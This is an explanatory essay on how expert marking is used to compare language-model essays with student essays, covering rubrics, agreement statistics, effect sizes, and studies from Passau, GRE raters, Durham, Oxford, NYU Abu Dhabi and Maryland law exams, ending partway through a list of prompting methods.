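# Do language models write better argumentative essays than students? What expert marking can and cannot show

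## How essays are marked and what it means to outperform students

An argumentative essay is a short text that takes a position on a disputed question, such as whether schools should teach children to cooperate or to compete, and supports it with reasons and evidence. Since 2023, several research groups have asked markers to score students' essays alongside generated essays, which a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) wrote from start to finish. These groups have reported higher marks for the generated essays. In the best-known comparison, from the University of Passau in Germany, *A large-scale comparison of human-written versus ChatGPT-generated essays* (Herbold, Hautli-Janisz and colleagues, 2023) compared ChatGPT's essays with those of secondary-school students. How much such a result shows depends on what goes into a mark and what "higher" refers to.

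Schools teach argumentative essays partly to train students' thinking. Herbold and colleagues describe them as a way for students to learn to examine a problem from different perspectives. Examiners set them because one short text gives evidence of several abilities. ETS runs the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school. Its *Analytical Writing Measure Scoring* lists what an essay should show: the ability to reason, assemble evidence for a position and communicate complex ideas, along with control of grammar. So a mark for an argumentative essay is partly a mark for language. A writer can gain points with better arguments or cleaner sentences, and readers can't tell which from the final mark.

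### Rubrics, overall scores and criterion scores

Markers usually work from a rubric. According to *Guiding Learning And Assessment Through Rubrics* (2021), a rubric consists of criteria such as organisation, descriptions of stronger and weaker work, and a scoring system, which can be labels such as "novice" and "proficient" or a numerical scale.

Markers commonly turn a rubric into a mark in one of two ways. In overall scoring, which the testing literature calls holistic, the marker gives one number for the whole essay. ETS scores GRE essays this way on a six-point scale and also scores them with e-rater, a computer program that identifies features of the text related to writing proficiency. An essay at level 6 has an insightful position and compelling reasons or persuasive examples. At level 4, the reasons are merely relevant and the organisation is adequate. An essay belongs at level 3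 if it has one or more of several flaws, such as heavy reliance on unsupported claims.

In criterion scoring, or analytic scoring, the marker gives a separate number for each criterion and then adds or averages them. An invented example shows how much can depend on this. Two students write about whether schools should ban phones. Essay A is fluent and tidy, but it makes the same point three times and offers almost no evidence. Essay B gives two good reasons, answers an objection and describes what happened at a school that tried a ban, all in clumsy English with many errors. A marker scores both from 0 to 6 on four criteria:

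| Criterion | Essay A | Essay B |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | 2 | 5 |
| Evidence | 1 | 5 |
| Organisation | 5 | 3 |
| Language | 6 | 2 |
| **Average** | **3.5** | **3.75** |

A marker who gave one overall score from the GRE descriptions would probably put Essay A at 3, because its unsupported claims are enough to keep it from scoring higher. Essay B is harder to score because its reasons fit level 5 but its errors fit level 3, so two careful markers could easily give it different scores.

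Criterion scoring involves a hidden decision about weights, even though it looks more transparent. Suppose the rubric split its language row into separate rows for grammar and vocabulary, and each essay earned its old language mark on both. Essay A would rise to 4.0 and Essay B would fall to 3.4, reversing their order, though neither text has changed and nobody has announced that language now counts double. Stanford's guide to rubric design treats weighting as the teacher's choice. All criteria may matter equally, or a passing grade may require success on two or three of them.

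### Marker agreement

Two people with the same rubric will still give different marks, and one person's standards can shift over a long day of marking. Large testing programs try to control these differences. *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE® General Test* describes how markers qualify on calibration sets, which should show that they can apply the rubric accurately at every level of the scale.

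Researchers use a coefficient to report how closely markers agree, and the choice of coefficient matters. If one marker gives four essays 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a more generous colleague gives them 3, 4, 5 and 6, the two agree perfectly about which essays are better and by how much, but they never give the same mark.

Cronbach's alpha treats this as perfect agreement. For k markers the formula is

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of each marker's variance / variance of the summed marks)

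where variance is a measure of spread. Here each marker's variance is 1.67, the summed marks (5, 7, 9 and 11) have a variance of 6.67, and alpha comes to 2 × (1 − 3.33/6.67) = 1. Krippendorff's alpha divides the disagreement between markers by the disagreement that chance would produce if the same marks fell on the essays at random, and subtracts the result from 1. On these marks it comes to about 0.71.

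The intraclass correlation is roughly the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between the essays. Its consistency version ignores a constant gap between markers and equals 1 in this example, while its absolute-agreement version counts the gap and equals about 0.77. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019) point out in *Intraclass correlation* that some systematic bias is present when the consistency value is the larger of the two.

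A generous marker does not bias a comparison of models and students if all markers get a similar mix of generated and student essays. If the generous marker happens to get most of the generated essays, those essays will seem better than they are.

It also matters whether a coefficient describes one marker or the average of several, since averaging cancels out a good deal of individual error. Cronbach's alpha describes the combined score. The gap can be very large. In an example far from essay marking, *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)* reports 0.75 for a single listener and 0.99 for the average of many, from the same ratings. Verbal labels don't help much, because their thresholds can vary. "Excellent" agreement starts at 0.75 in that paper and above 0.9 in *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function*, though both credit their scale to the methodologists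 Koo and Li.

Even very high agreement only establishes that markers reward the same things. They could all be rewarding fluency.

### Cohen's d

Suppose generated essays average 4.5 on some scale and student essays average 4.0. Is half a point a lot? That depends on how widely scores normally vary, and Cohen's d, the most common effect size in this literature, builds the variation in:

d = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

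The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between a score and its group's average. Researchers usually pool it across the two groups, giving more weight to the larger one. If the pooled standard deviation is 1.0, then d = (4.5 − 4.0)/1.0 = 0.5.

Suppose instead that the students all come from one selective class and write essays of similar quality, so the pooled standard deviation is only 0.5. The gap is still half a point, but d is now 1.0. Inconsistent marking makes d smaller because it adds random spread to the scores. Since d depends on the writers and markers as well as the gap, two studies with the same gap in points can report quite different effect sizes.

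The statistician Jacob Cohen suggested calling an effect size of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, calls these values arbitrary and prefers to compare effects with related findings. Coe (2002), in *It's the Effect Size, Stupid*, says an effect of 0.5 is about the difference in height between 14- and 18-year-old girls. He also says that one grade in mathematics or English in the GCSE, the exams pupils in England take at 16, corresponds to an effect of 0.5 to 0.7.

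A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap in marks at least as large as the one observed if there were really no difference. It depends on the number of essays as well as the size of the gap, so with enough essays a trivial difference becomes statistically significant.

### Four meanings of "outperform"

The plainest meaning of "models outperform students" is that generated essays have the higher average. This is what Cohen's d measures.

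A reader might instead take the sentence to mean that a randomly chosen generated essay will probably have a higher mark than a randomly chosen student essay. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve with equal spread, easystats' *Convert Standardized Differences to Common Language Effect Sizes* gives the probability as Φ(d/√2). Here Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The probability is 64% for d = 0.5 and 76% for d = 1.0, so even with an effect that Cohen would call large, the student essay has the higher mark in about one pairing in four.

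"Outperform" can also mean that the best generated essay beats the best student essay. This is the meaning closest to "models can write better than people can", but the result depends heavily on how many essays each side has. The best of a thousand essays will usually beat the best of ten from the same writers. A model can also produce a hundred essays on one topic for somebody to pick from, which no student does in an exam.

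Finally, the claim may be that generated essays earn higher marks in blind marking, where markers don't know whether a person or a model wrote each essay. Markers who know that some of the essays are machine-written, but not which, can still guess and mark accordingly. Marking is fully blind only if the markers have no idea that any of the essays came from a machine.

These meanings can come apart. Here are ten invented student essays and ten invented generated essays, again on a scale from 0 to 6, as blind markers scored them:

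| Source | Scores | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 6, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 3.6 | 6 |
| Model | 5, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 3 | 4.0 | 5 |

In this sample, the model has the higher average mark, but the best essay is a student's. Of the 100 possible pairings of a student essay with a generated one, the student essay has the higher mark in 55, the generated essay in 40, and 5 are ties. The model's average is higher because it wrote no bad essays, while four of the students wrote very bad ones. I don't think statistics can settle whether that counts as writing better.

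Cohen's d does not show this. It is about 0.27 in the model's favour, which the bell-curve formula converts to a 57% chance that the generated essay wins a pairing, but the generated essay actually wins 40 in 100. The formula's assumptions fail because the student scores fall into two clumps and spread far more widely than the model's. Perugini, Calignano and Pastore (2026), in *Not normal*, warn that distributions with very different shapes can produce the same standardised difference. The simple remedy is to count the pairs directly, as the documentation for effectsize, a package for the statistical language R, recommends when the bell-curve assumptions don't hold.

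Knowing the source of each essay could also change which group scores higher on average. Suppose a second panel marks the same twenty essays, knowing which were generated, and takes one point off each of those because it dislikes machine writing. The model's average drops to 3.0, below the students' 3.6. A panel that admired the technology might add a point instead.

### Students, topics, prompt and markers

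Anyone who sets up a comparison has to choose the students, the topics, the prompt and the markers. Each choice can move the result.

The result depends on which students form the comparison group. They may be 16-year-olds or undergraduates, native speakers or learners of English, candidates under exam pressure or volunteers with nothing at stake. If generated essays average 4.5 and the standard deviation is 1.0 in every group, d is 0.5 in the model's favour when the students average 4.0, and 0.5 in the students' favour when they average 5.0.

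Essay topics differ in how much specific knowledge they require. A writer can discuss cooperation and competition from general knowledge, and a factual slip is unlikely to matter much. A writer can make more mistakes on a topic that requires close use of a novel or supplied documents, and a student who has spent a term on the material has an advantage.

The prompt is the instruction that the model receives. It may be a single line with the topic and a word count, or include the rubric, a role to play and an example of a top-scoring essay. A one-line prompt shows what a casual user would get, while a more detailed one comes closer to the best the model can do. The comparison is less fair to the students if the prompt includes the rubric and they haven't seen it.

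Marks depend on the markers' training and habits as well as the rubric the researchers give them. A panel of language teachers may penalise errors more heavily than a panel of history teachers would, and that alone could reverse the ranking of the two phone-ban essays.

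## The 2023 Passau study: teachers rate ChatGPT and student essays

In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Herbold and colleagues at the University of Passau asked German teachers to mark English essays without telling them which ones ChatGPT had written. They published the results in *Scientific Reports* that October. OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, had already reported that GPT-4 did well in a range of school and admissions exams. The Passau group considered this limited evidence because OpenAI was testing its own product and hadn't released the model's written answers, the marks on separate criteria or any measure of how well the markers agreed.

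The results apply to the versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 available on the ChatGPT website on 22 March 2023. The group noted in the published paper that both models had changed since then.

### The essays

The student essays came from a data set that two computer scientists in Darmstadt had built for research on software that recognises arguments. For *Annotating Argument Components and Relations in Persuasive Essays*, Stab and Gurevych (2014) drew 90 essays at random from the feedback section of Essay Forum, a website where people post their English writing for comment. They replaced four that were not argumentative in style and had significant language flaws. According to the university's press release (Haimerl, 2023), Annette Hautli-Janisz, the group's computational linguist, had the idea of using this set, which other researchers had already used repeatedly.

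Each student essay had its own topic, such as whether newspapers will become a thing of the past. For every topic, the group gave each model a one-line prompt asking for an essay of about 200 words, with no rubric or example answer. The group chose 200 because ChatGPT typically wrote more than 400 words when asked for 300. The generated essays averaged about 250 words, and the student essays averaged 339. There were 270 essays in all, one per topic from the students and from each model.

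*AI, write an essay for me*, the preprint of the study (Herbold, Hautli-Janisz and colleagues, 2023), prints all three essays on whether students should learn to compete or to cooperate. The student firmly supports cooperation in primary school, because working together teaches children to listen and to compromise, and because competition depends on cooperation anyway. The student's example is an Olympic athlete, who needs a coach and people to take care of diet and medical treatment, so "the success belongs to the whole team". This is a real argument, and the example gives it some support. The English is shaky, with phrases like "more excellence", and at one crucial point the student writes that greater goals require more "competition", where the argument plainly needs "cooperation".

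The GPT-3.5 essay has a paragraph on the benefits of competition, a paragraph on the benefits of cooperation, and a conclusion that educators should "strike a balance between the two". The GPT-4 essay follows nearly the same plan but is a little better connected, because it introduces cooperation as a remedy for the stress and rivalry that competition can cause. Both essays are fluent and free of obvious errors, but neither mentions a particular person, event or place. Both recommend a balance, although the question was whether to teach competition or cooperation.

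Herbold and colleagues don't print the marks for these three essays, and one set can't represent all 90. A reader could reasonably prefer the student's essay or GPT-4's, depending on how much they think the errors should count.

### The teachers and the marking scales

The markers were secondary-school teachers who had signed up for a two-hour online course on ChatGPT taught by the researchers. Of the 139 who registered, 129 worked at a Gymnasium, the academic track of German secondary education, and about half were experienced teachers who had earned a promotion. The course began with a lecture and discussion about language models. After about 45 minutes, the researchers explained the questionnaire and gave the teachers 30 minutes to complete it. About a fifth opted out.

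The other 111 teachers each received six randomly chosen essays, and 108 of them marked all six. Herbold and colleagues report 658 ratings in total, but their breakdowns by teacher and by essay both add up to 656. Nearly every essay had two or three markers.

The teachers scored each essay from 0 to 6 on seven criteria, which the group took from guidelines of the education ministry of Lower Saxony, a German state. Three of the criteria are mainly about content:

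- topic and completeness
- logic and composition
- expressiveness and comprehensiveness

The other four scales are about language. They are "language mastery", which covers correctness, "complexity", which covers sentence structure, "vocabulary and text linking", and "language constructs". Each level on each scale has a short description. On the logic scale, for example, an essay at level 3 has errors in its logical structure, one at level 4 is mostly logical, one at level 5 has a consistent structure and sound reasoning, and one at level 6 must show "profound reasoning".

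### The results

Students had the lowest average on every criterion and GPT-4 had the highest. The last two columns give the effect sizes Herbold and colleagues reported for each model's lead over the students. Effect sizes calculated from the averages and standard deviations in their paper are somewhat smaller.

| Criterion | Students | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | d, GPT-3.5 | d, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
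| Topic and completeness | 3.58 | 4.24 | 4.54 | 0.77 | 1.09 |
| Logic and composition | 3.64 | 4.29 | 4.64 | 0.84 | 1.20 |
| Expressiveness and comprehensiveness | 3.42 | 3.90 | 4.23 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Language mastery | 3.90 | 5.03 | 5.25 | 1.15 | 1.43 |
| Complexity | 3.72 | 4.20 | 4.60 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Vocabulary and text linking | 3.78 | 4.41 | 4.81 | 0.76 | 1.27 |
| Language constructs | 3.80 | 4.47 | 4.73 | 0.82 | 1.15 |
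| **Overall** | **3.69** | **4.36** | **4.68** | | |

All the differences between the students and the models were statistically significant, even after the group corrected for multiple testing. The evidence that GPT-4 wrote better than GPT-3.5 is weaker. GPT-4 had a higher average on all seven criteria, but the difference was significant only for logic, complexity and vocabulary, with effect sizes of 0.45 to 0.50.

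GPT-4's overall lead over the students is almost exactly one point. On the logic scale, one point separates a mostly logical essay from one with sound reasoning throughout, a difference that would matter to a student. But GPT-4's average for logic was 4.64, short of the level for sound reasoning, so the typical teacher rated its essay as competent rather than brilliant. The groups' marks also overlapped a good deal, since the standard deviation was more than one point in each group.

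Steffen Herbold told Haimerl that he was surprised by how clear the outcome was. The averages do seem clear, but it is harder to work out which students the models outscored and what the teachers were rewarding.

### Who wrote the student essays

The paper calls the writers high-school students, but this is partly a guess. The group had no information about their ages and inferred from the essay topics that they were probably in grades 11 to 13, and so at least 16. The paper also describes the forum as one that German high-school students frequent. Stab and Gurevych, who collected the essays, say that students post there while preparing for standardised tests, but mention neither age nor country.

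One such test is IELTS, which people often take to show that their English is good enough for study or work abroad. *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025) describes a later set of 402 essays from the same forum, many of which answer IELTS questions. So the comparison group may well include university applicants or working adults from many countries. They might write better or worse than a class of German 17-year-olds, and we can't tell which from the study.

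Neither the writers nor the teachers were native speakers of English, which Herbold and colleagues call the most important limit on their results. But they add that the writers had sought help from native speakers, so the essays had been revised at least once and were probably above average for non-native writers.

This is doubtful because people post essays on a feedback forum to get corrections, so the text at the top of a thread is usually the uncorrected draft. For example, zchen1987 (2010) posted a practice essay in *IELTS-Should children cooperative spirit and a competitive mind* two weeks before an IELTS test. The essay is on much the same topic as the sample essays, though it may not be among the 90. The writer noticed a missing "than" in the last sentence and changed "composited" to "made up" only after other members had replied. One reply praised the essay and discussed the topic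 without correcting any English.

Some forum members may have posted corrected versions later, and Stab and Gurevych don't specify which version they collected. But the sample essay in the Passau study still contains the phrase "a more cooperative attitudes", which a native speaker would surely have fixed. The teachers probably marked drafts, so the student essays shouldn't count as polished work. The comparison is still fair in one way, because ChatGPT's essays were first drafts too.

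Herbold and colleagues expect that native speakers would have done better on language, by an unknown amount, but see no strong reason why their arguments would have been better. They conclude that the models would at least have matched them. The published averages allow a rough check. If native-speaking students had matched GPT-4 on all four language criteria and scored the same as the forum writers on content, their overall average would be 4.29. GPT-4 would still be ahead, but by 0.4 of a point instead of 1.0, and GPT-3.5, at 4.36, would have almost no lead.

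Even that calculation may overstate the models' advantage, because it is only valid if weak English doesn't affect the argument. Students writing in a second language have less attention to spare for the reasoning and may drop a subtle point that is too hard to express. The paper also acknowledges that writers with university degrees or expertise in a field would probably have narrowed the gap, whatever their native language.

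Later writers sometimes overlook these limits. Fürstenberg (2025), in a German chapter on machine feedback in schools, cites the study for the unqualified claim that the technology produces better texts than pupils do. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) states more carefully that teachers rated ChatGPT's essays above those of non-native students, which is the claim the study's design supports.

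### Language marks and content marks

The models' higher overall averages don't just reflect better language, although four of the seven criteria concern it. On the three content criteria alone, the students average 3.55, GPT-3.5 4.14 and GPT-4 4.47. Dropping the language criteria reduces GPT-4's lead over the students only from 0.99 to 0.92. GPT-4's effect size for logic, 1.20, is larger than those for complexity and language constructs.

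This is a good reply if the teachers judged content and language separately, but there are reasons to doubt that they could. When the student wrote "competition" where the argument needed "cooperation", one teacher might have seen a wrong word and taken off a point for language, while another might have seen a contradiction and taken off a point for logic. A writer with weak English makes many such slips.

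Herbold and colleagues could have tested whether fluent prose raised the content marks by correcting the English in some of the student essays, leaving the arguments alone, and giving the original and corrected versions to different teachers. If the content marks had risen along with the language marks, part of the gap in content marks would have been due to language. Without such a test, the high content scores show that teachers thought the generated essays were better argued, but not how much of that impression came from the fluent prose.

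The wording of the content scales may also have helped the models. Herbold and colleagues give the top levels for topic and completeness only to essays that consider all aspects of the task, and put "superficial and one-sided" essays near the bottom. No scale has a level for taking a clear position. A teacher who followed the wording closely would have had some reason to prefer ChatGPT's balanced essays to one that argues for cooperation throughout, even though argumentative essays are supposed to argue for something. But an essay has to be "consistently persuasive" to reach the top level for expressiveness, the content criterion on which GPT-4 had its smallest lead.

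The students and ChatGPT may also have been given different tasks. Forum members often answer full exam questions, such as the one zchen1987 posted, which asked for a discussion of both views and then the writer's own opinion. ChatGPT received only a short topic. If some students were following narrower instructions, which the teachers didn't see, their essays could have looked incomplete for reasons unrelated to their writing.

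### Length and prompt

The student essays were about a third longer than the generated ones. This should have helped the students on most criteria, since a longer essay has room for more reasons and more detail, and detail is part of the scale for expressiveness. The researchers kept the generated essays short so that ChatGPT wouldn't gain an advantage from length. The generated essays still scored higher, which makes their lead on the content criteria more impressive.

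Language mastery is a possible exception, because writing longer essays may have lowered the students' marks. The descriptions on that scale refer to "some", "multiple" or "many" rule violations, with no adjustment for length. A student who makes errors at a steady rate will make about a third more in 339 words than in 250, and a teacher who goes by the number of errors will give a lower mark. This can't explain much of the gap, because ChatGPT's essays had so few errors.

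The simple prompt probably put the models at a disadvantage. OpenAI's exam tests used a structured template and an example of a good essay. The Passau group wanted something closer to ordinary use, so it typed a single line into the public website and kept the response. Because each model wrote only one essay per topic, we can't tell from the study how much the quality would vary if someone asked the same question ten times. For comparing averages, though, one essay on each of 90 topics is much more useful than 90 essays on one topic.

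### The teachers as markers

All the essays were in English, but many of the teachers probably taught other subjects. The group knew that the participants' subjects included languages, religion or ethics, and science, but for data protection reasons it didn't know who taught what. A science teacher may never have marked essays like these, which English teachers mark every week.

Herbold and colleagues reply that they told applicants part of the course would be in English, which should have put off anyone who couldn't read it. They also asked the teachers to assess their own English and to state how confident they were in each rating, and found only weak correlations between these answers and the marks (0.11 to 0.28). Finally, they report high agreement between markers, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.89 for language mastery and more than 0.9 for everything else. They infer from this that other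 markers would probably have reached similar results.

The weak correlations mean that teachers with better English gave slightly higher marks in general. Because teachers received the essays at random, this shouldn't favour either ChatGPT or the students. The more important concern is that teachers with weaker English may have seen a bigger gap between the two, perhaps because fluent writing impressed them more. The correlations don't test this, but the group's data is public, so somebody could still compare the size of the gap among the most and least proficient teachers.

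The teachers' agreement evidently reflects similar standards, but a panel of experienced English examiners might not share them. GPT-4's average of 5.25 for language mastery is a little odd, because an essay with a few minor errors already qualifies for a 6 on that scale, and the GPT-4 sample has no obvious errors. Perhaps some teachers never give full marks, or they were marking something other than correctness.

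The teachers had just spent 45 minutes learning about ChatGPT from the researchers. Before the marking began, the researchers also explained the goal of the study and how they had obtained the essays. Haimerl reports that the teachers were unaware of the origin of the texts. This is true of each individual essay, but the teachers had good reason to expect that ChatGPT had written some of them, so the marking was only partly blind.

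The teachers also had clues to which essays were generated. Every generated essay had a final section beginning "In conclusion", and the opening sentences were very similar. Two thirds of the essays came from ChatGPT, so a teacher with six essays would typically have had four generated ones and two by students. After reading a couple of the generated essays, an attentive teacher could have started to tell the two kinds apart. The group doesn't report asking the teachers to guess the source, so there is no way to compare the marks of those who could tell with the marks of those who couldn't.

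This could have helped either side. A teacher worried about cheating might have marked down essays that looked like ChatGPT's, in which case the true gap was larger than the reported one. A teacher who came to the course out of enthusiasm might have marked them up. Tidy five-paragraph prose could also have become the teachers' standard, making the student essays look rough by comparison.

The teachers also had only thirty minutes for six essays, or five minutes each to read about 280 words, choose a level on seven scales and rate their own confidence. This is fairly realistic, since teachers with a stack of homework may not spend much longer. But a quick reader notices paragraphing and grammar sooner than a gap in the reasoning, and all of ChatGPT's essays were well organised on the surface.

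### Topics that need few facts

Herbold and colleagues acknowledge that topics like cooperation and the future of newspapers suited the models. In 2023, ChatGPT was notorious for confidently stating falsehoods, but they conclude that this was not a problem here because the topics called for reflection on general ideas. They add that teachers may have missed subtle factual errors, and that the topics people bring to a feedback forum may not be typical of essay topics. The results therefore have little bearing on essays that depend on set texts or documents.

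The student essays had been on the public internet for years, so they might have been in the models' training data. The group couldn't rule this out, because OpenAI doesn't disclose what it trains on. But the group found that the generated essays didn't resemble the student ones at all, which is decent evidence against copying. It also argues that some exposure to such general topics is expected and harmless, because learning about concepts like cooperation is different from memorising the answer to a specific task.

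The scales also gave the teachers no direct way to penalise a false statement, because none of the seven criteria covers accuracy or the quality of evidence. This helped the models, but it could have helped students as well. In the forum thread from 2010, zchen1987 cites a study of "300 or so" primary-school pupils to support the case for cooperation, but doesn't name the researchers or say where the study appeared. The Passau scales had no criterion under which a teacher could question whether the study existed.

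## Rating studies with other students, topics, prompts and models

The Passau result depends on anonymous forum writers and on teachers who may never have taught English. Other researchers have run similar comparisons with better-documented students and more experienced markers. On general opinion questions, most models still did better than the average writer. On university coursework, students usually did about as well as the models of 2023 and sometimes did better.

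### GRE essays

*Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment* (Zhong, Hao and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models with the help of ETS raters. The researchers picked two topics at random from the GRE's published list: whether governments should refuse to fund research with unclear consequences, and whether understanding a society requires studying its major cities. They gave each model the exam's wording plus a request for about 500 words, the typical length of a GRE essay. The ten models each wrote 100 essays per topic, or 2,000 in all.

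Professional GRE raters scored the essays from 0 to 6 without knowing that a machine had written any of them. But the better models' essays on the same topic were very similar in meaning, so a rater who read many of them in a row might have become suspicious.

| Model | Period | Raters' average | Essays scoring 5 or 6 | e-rater's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | mid-2024 | 4.78 | 71% | 5.08 |
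| GPT-4o | mid-2024 | 4.67 | 61% | 5.32 |
| GPT-4 | mid-2023 | 4.53 | 50.5% | 5.01 |
| GPT-3.5 | mid-2023 | 4.42 | 40.5% | 5.00 |
| Llama 3 8B | mid-2024 | 4.17 | 17% | 4.96 |
| Bard | mid-2023 | 4.02 | 13% | 4.71 |
| Vicuna | mid-2023 | 3.88 | 8% | 4.55 |
| Mistral 7B | mid-2023 | 3.85 | 5.5% | 4.53 |
| Koala | mid-2023 | 3.79 | 3% | 4.45 |
| Llama 13B | mid-2023 | 1.82 | 0% | 4.04 |

Six of the ten averages fall between 4 (a competent analysis) and 5 (a generally thoughtful and well-developed one). Vicuna and Koala, which are versions of Llama 13B with further training, scored about two points higher than Llama itself. So the result depends a lot on which language model is used.

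Zhong and colleagues also sampled 200 essays that people wrote for the GRE in 2021, but they used these to train detection software and don't report their average score, so the human benchmark has to come from official statistics. According to ETS's *GRE General Test Interpretive Data* (2025), 925,853 people took the writing test between July 2021 and June 2024, with an average score of 3.44 and a standard deviation of 0.87. ETS gives a similar average, 3.49, for the three years from July 2020.

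Nine of the ten models therefore scored higher than the average test-taker. Gemini scored 1.34 points higher, or about one and a half standard deviations. ETS reports that 85% of test-takers score below 4.5, so a person with Gemini's average would be in the top 15%.

This comparison is rough because the two sets of scores come from different procedures. ETS scores real test-takers' essays with e-rater as well as human raters, and reports the results in half points. Until September 2023 the test also included a second essay, a critique of someone else's argument, so most of the official scores cover both tasks. These differences probably can't explain a gap of more than a point. If anything, counting e-rater's scores would have raised the models' marks.

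Herbold and colleagues expected writers with university degrees to narrow the gap found in the Passau study, and the GRE figures help test this. People who take the GRE are applying to graduate school, so most have a degree or are about to get one. GPT-4 still averaged 1.09 points more than they did, about the same as its lead over the forum writers in Passau, though the test-takers had only 30 minutes.

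The models' lead in this test came from more top scores as well as fewer low ones. None of Gemini's 200 essays scored below 4, while 63% of test-takers score below 4. Gemini and GPT-4o each got a 6 for 6.5% of their essays, but only about 1% of test-takers get an official 6.0. This comparison exaggerates the difference at the top, because an official score combines more than one rating, so a single generous rater can't produce a 6.0.

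Fluency explains part of the high scores, though perhaps less than one might expect. The e-rater program gave every model a higher average score than the human raters did. Llama 13B, for example, averaged 4.04 from e-rater and 1.82 from the raters. Zhong and colleagues explain that the program relies on features such as grammar and mechanics, and that the generated essays combined nearly flawless language with shallow content. The human raters evidently marked the essays down for shallow content, but they still scored the best models well above the average applicant.

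### University coursework

Physicists at Durham University were among the first to test a model on real coursework. In *The Death of the Short-Form Physics Essay in the Coming AI Revolution* (2022), Yeadon, Inyang and colleagues had five markers grade ten machine-written submissions of five short essays each. The submissions averaged 71%, a first-class mark and the same as the module's existing average.

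A module average is a weak benchmark, because the markers who produced it may have been stricter or more generous than the five in the experiment. Yeadon, Agra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating AI and Human Authorship Quality in Academic Writing through Physics Essays*, had the same markers score work by students and GPT-4. The module covers the history and philosophy of physics, and some of its questions call for an argument, such as whether Kuhn or Popper describes physics more accurately. Students had 48 hours to answer five questions in up to 300 words each. Five people who had worked on the module each scored 30 student submissions and 30 by GPT-4, without knowing who had written which.

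The students averaged 66.9 and GPT-4 averaged 65.7, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.107). Yeadon and colleagues conclude that the two are reaching parity. However, all five markers gave the students the higher average, by between 0.8 and 1.4 points. They all read the same 60 submissions, so their results aren't independent, but a small lead for the students seems more likely than an exact tie.

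A bigger problem is that the markers disagreed with each other. The strictest averaged about 62 and the most generous about 73, a gap roughly ten times as large as the one between students and GPT-4. The intraclass correlations were close to zero, so one marker's score for a submission was almost no help in predicting another's. If experienced markers can't agree on which physics essays are better, we can't use their averages to judge whether GPT-4's were as good as the students'. The averages do show that a student who handed in GPT-4's work could have expected about the usual mark, partly because most work on such a module gets a mark in the sixties.

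In *ChatGPT versus human essayists*, Revell, Yeadon and colleagues (2024) chose a task they expected to be hard for a model. The task, which first-year English students at Oxford do, was to write commentaries on short passages of Old English poetry from *Beowulf* and two other poems. The study compared 28 student commentaries with 40 by GPT-4, and experienced Oxford markers scored each one once. The students averaged 63.6 and GPT-4 about 60.5.

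This difference wasn't significant either (p = 0.10), and Revell and colleagues describe the performance as comparable. I read it differently, because their test statistic implies an effect size of about 0.4 in the students' favour, which is closer to Cohen's "medium" than to his "small". With 68 essays, a real difference of that size could easily fail to reach significance.

The markers' comments also point to a real difference between the best students' essays and GPT-4's. The best students drew on published criticism and other poems, and analysed the effect of individual words and sounds. GPT-4's essays had better structure and a suitable academic tone, but tended to describe the passage instead of analysing it. One wrongly cited the phrase *heawan þohton* ("intended to strike") as an example of alliteration.

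The size of the gap is sensitive to a few commentaries. One marker gave two of GPT-4's commentaries 25 and 30, and without them its average would be about 62. But Revell and colleagues had generated 48 commentaries and discarded eight before the marking began, for faults such as answering in bullet points or discussing the wrong passage. If the markers had given those eight an average of 40, GPT-4's overall average would have been about 57. The marking was also only partly blind, since the markers knew what the study was about.

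*Perception, performance, and detectability of conversational artificial intelligence across 32 university courses* (Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues, 2023) covered far more subjects. Lecturers at New York University Abu Dhabi each supplied ten questions from a course, with three randomly chosen student answers to each question. In January 2023, the researchers pasted each question unchanged into ChatGPT and collected three different answers. Three graders per course then scored all six sets of answers, using the lecturer's rubric and model solutions. The lecturers were told not to tell the graders that ChatGPT had written some of the answers.

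ChatGPT matched or beat the students on nine of the 32 courses according to the results section, or twelve according to the discussion section. Either way, the students did better on most courses. This is only loose evidence about essays, since at least 87 of the 320 questions required pure mathematics or computer code. The graders also agreed least on essay-based courses, which made up four of the six courses where agreement was below 0.6.

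### Newer models on law exams

The models in these university studies are old. The most recent results come from the University of Maryland's law school, where Andrew Blair-Stanek, Donald Tobin and other professors have repeatedly given a model their final exams and graded its answers on the same curve as their students'. The answers have to reason towards a conclusion, but they aren't quite argumentative essays, because law exams usually ask students to apply legal rules to a set of facts.

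The improvement was very fast at first. The Faculty Lounge's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+* (2025) reports that GPT-4-turbo's answers would have earned between a D and a B+. Three semesters later, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 got three A+s, an A, an A-minus, two B+s and a B. A curve ranks students against their classmates, so an A+ puts an answer among the best in the class, which is a much stronger result than beating the class average.

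In spring 2026 the professors repeated the experiment with GPT-5.5, which got two A+s, five other grades in the A range and a B+, according to TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026). The professors suggest that progress on their exams may have stalled but add that the pattern could be noise. Eight exams a year is a small sample, and GPT-5.5's worst grade was better than o3's. Grades also can't rise above A+, but this limit can't fully explain the apparent stall, because GPT-5.5 got less than an A+ on six of the eight exams.

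The published summaries don't report whether the professors knew which answers were the model's. If they did, the grades may reflect their expectations as well as the quality of the answers.

### How much the prompt matters

Researchers have prompted models in different ways but reported all the results as "ChatGPT's" score. Some simply asked for an essay, while others included the rubric in the prompt. Others asked for the essay one section at a time, which leaves some of the planning to a person, or generated several essays and kept the best, which adds human judgment to the process.

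The best way to find out how much this matters is to vary the prompt while keeping the task and the marker the same. Wani, Liem and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility of Assessment Types to AI-Generated Content in Digital Health*, did this at La Trobe University in Australia. Three of their tasks required extended writing: a reflection on a work placement, a business case and a proposal for a digital health system. For each task, they produced one essay in each of four ways:

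- GPT-4 received the full instructions at once.
- GPT-4 wrote the essay part by part.
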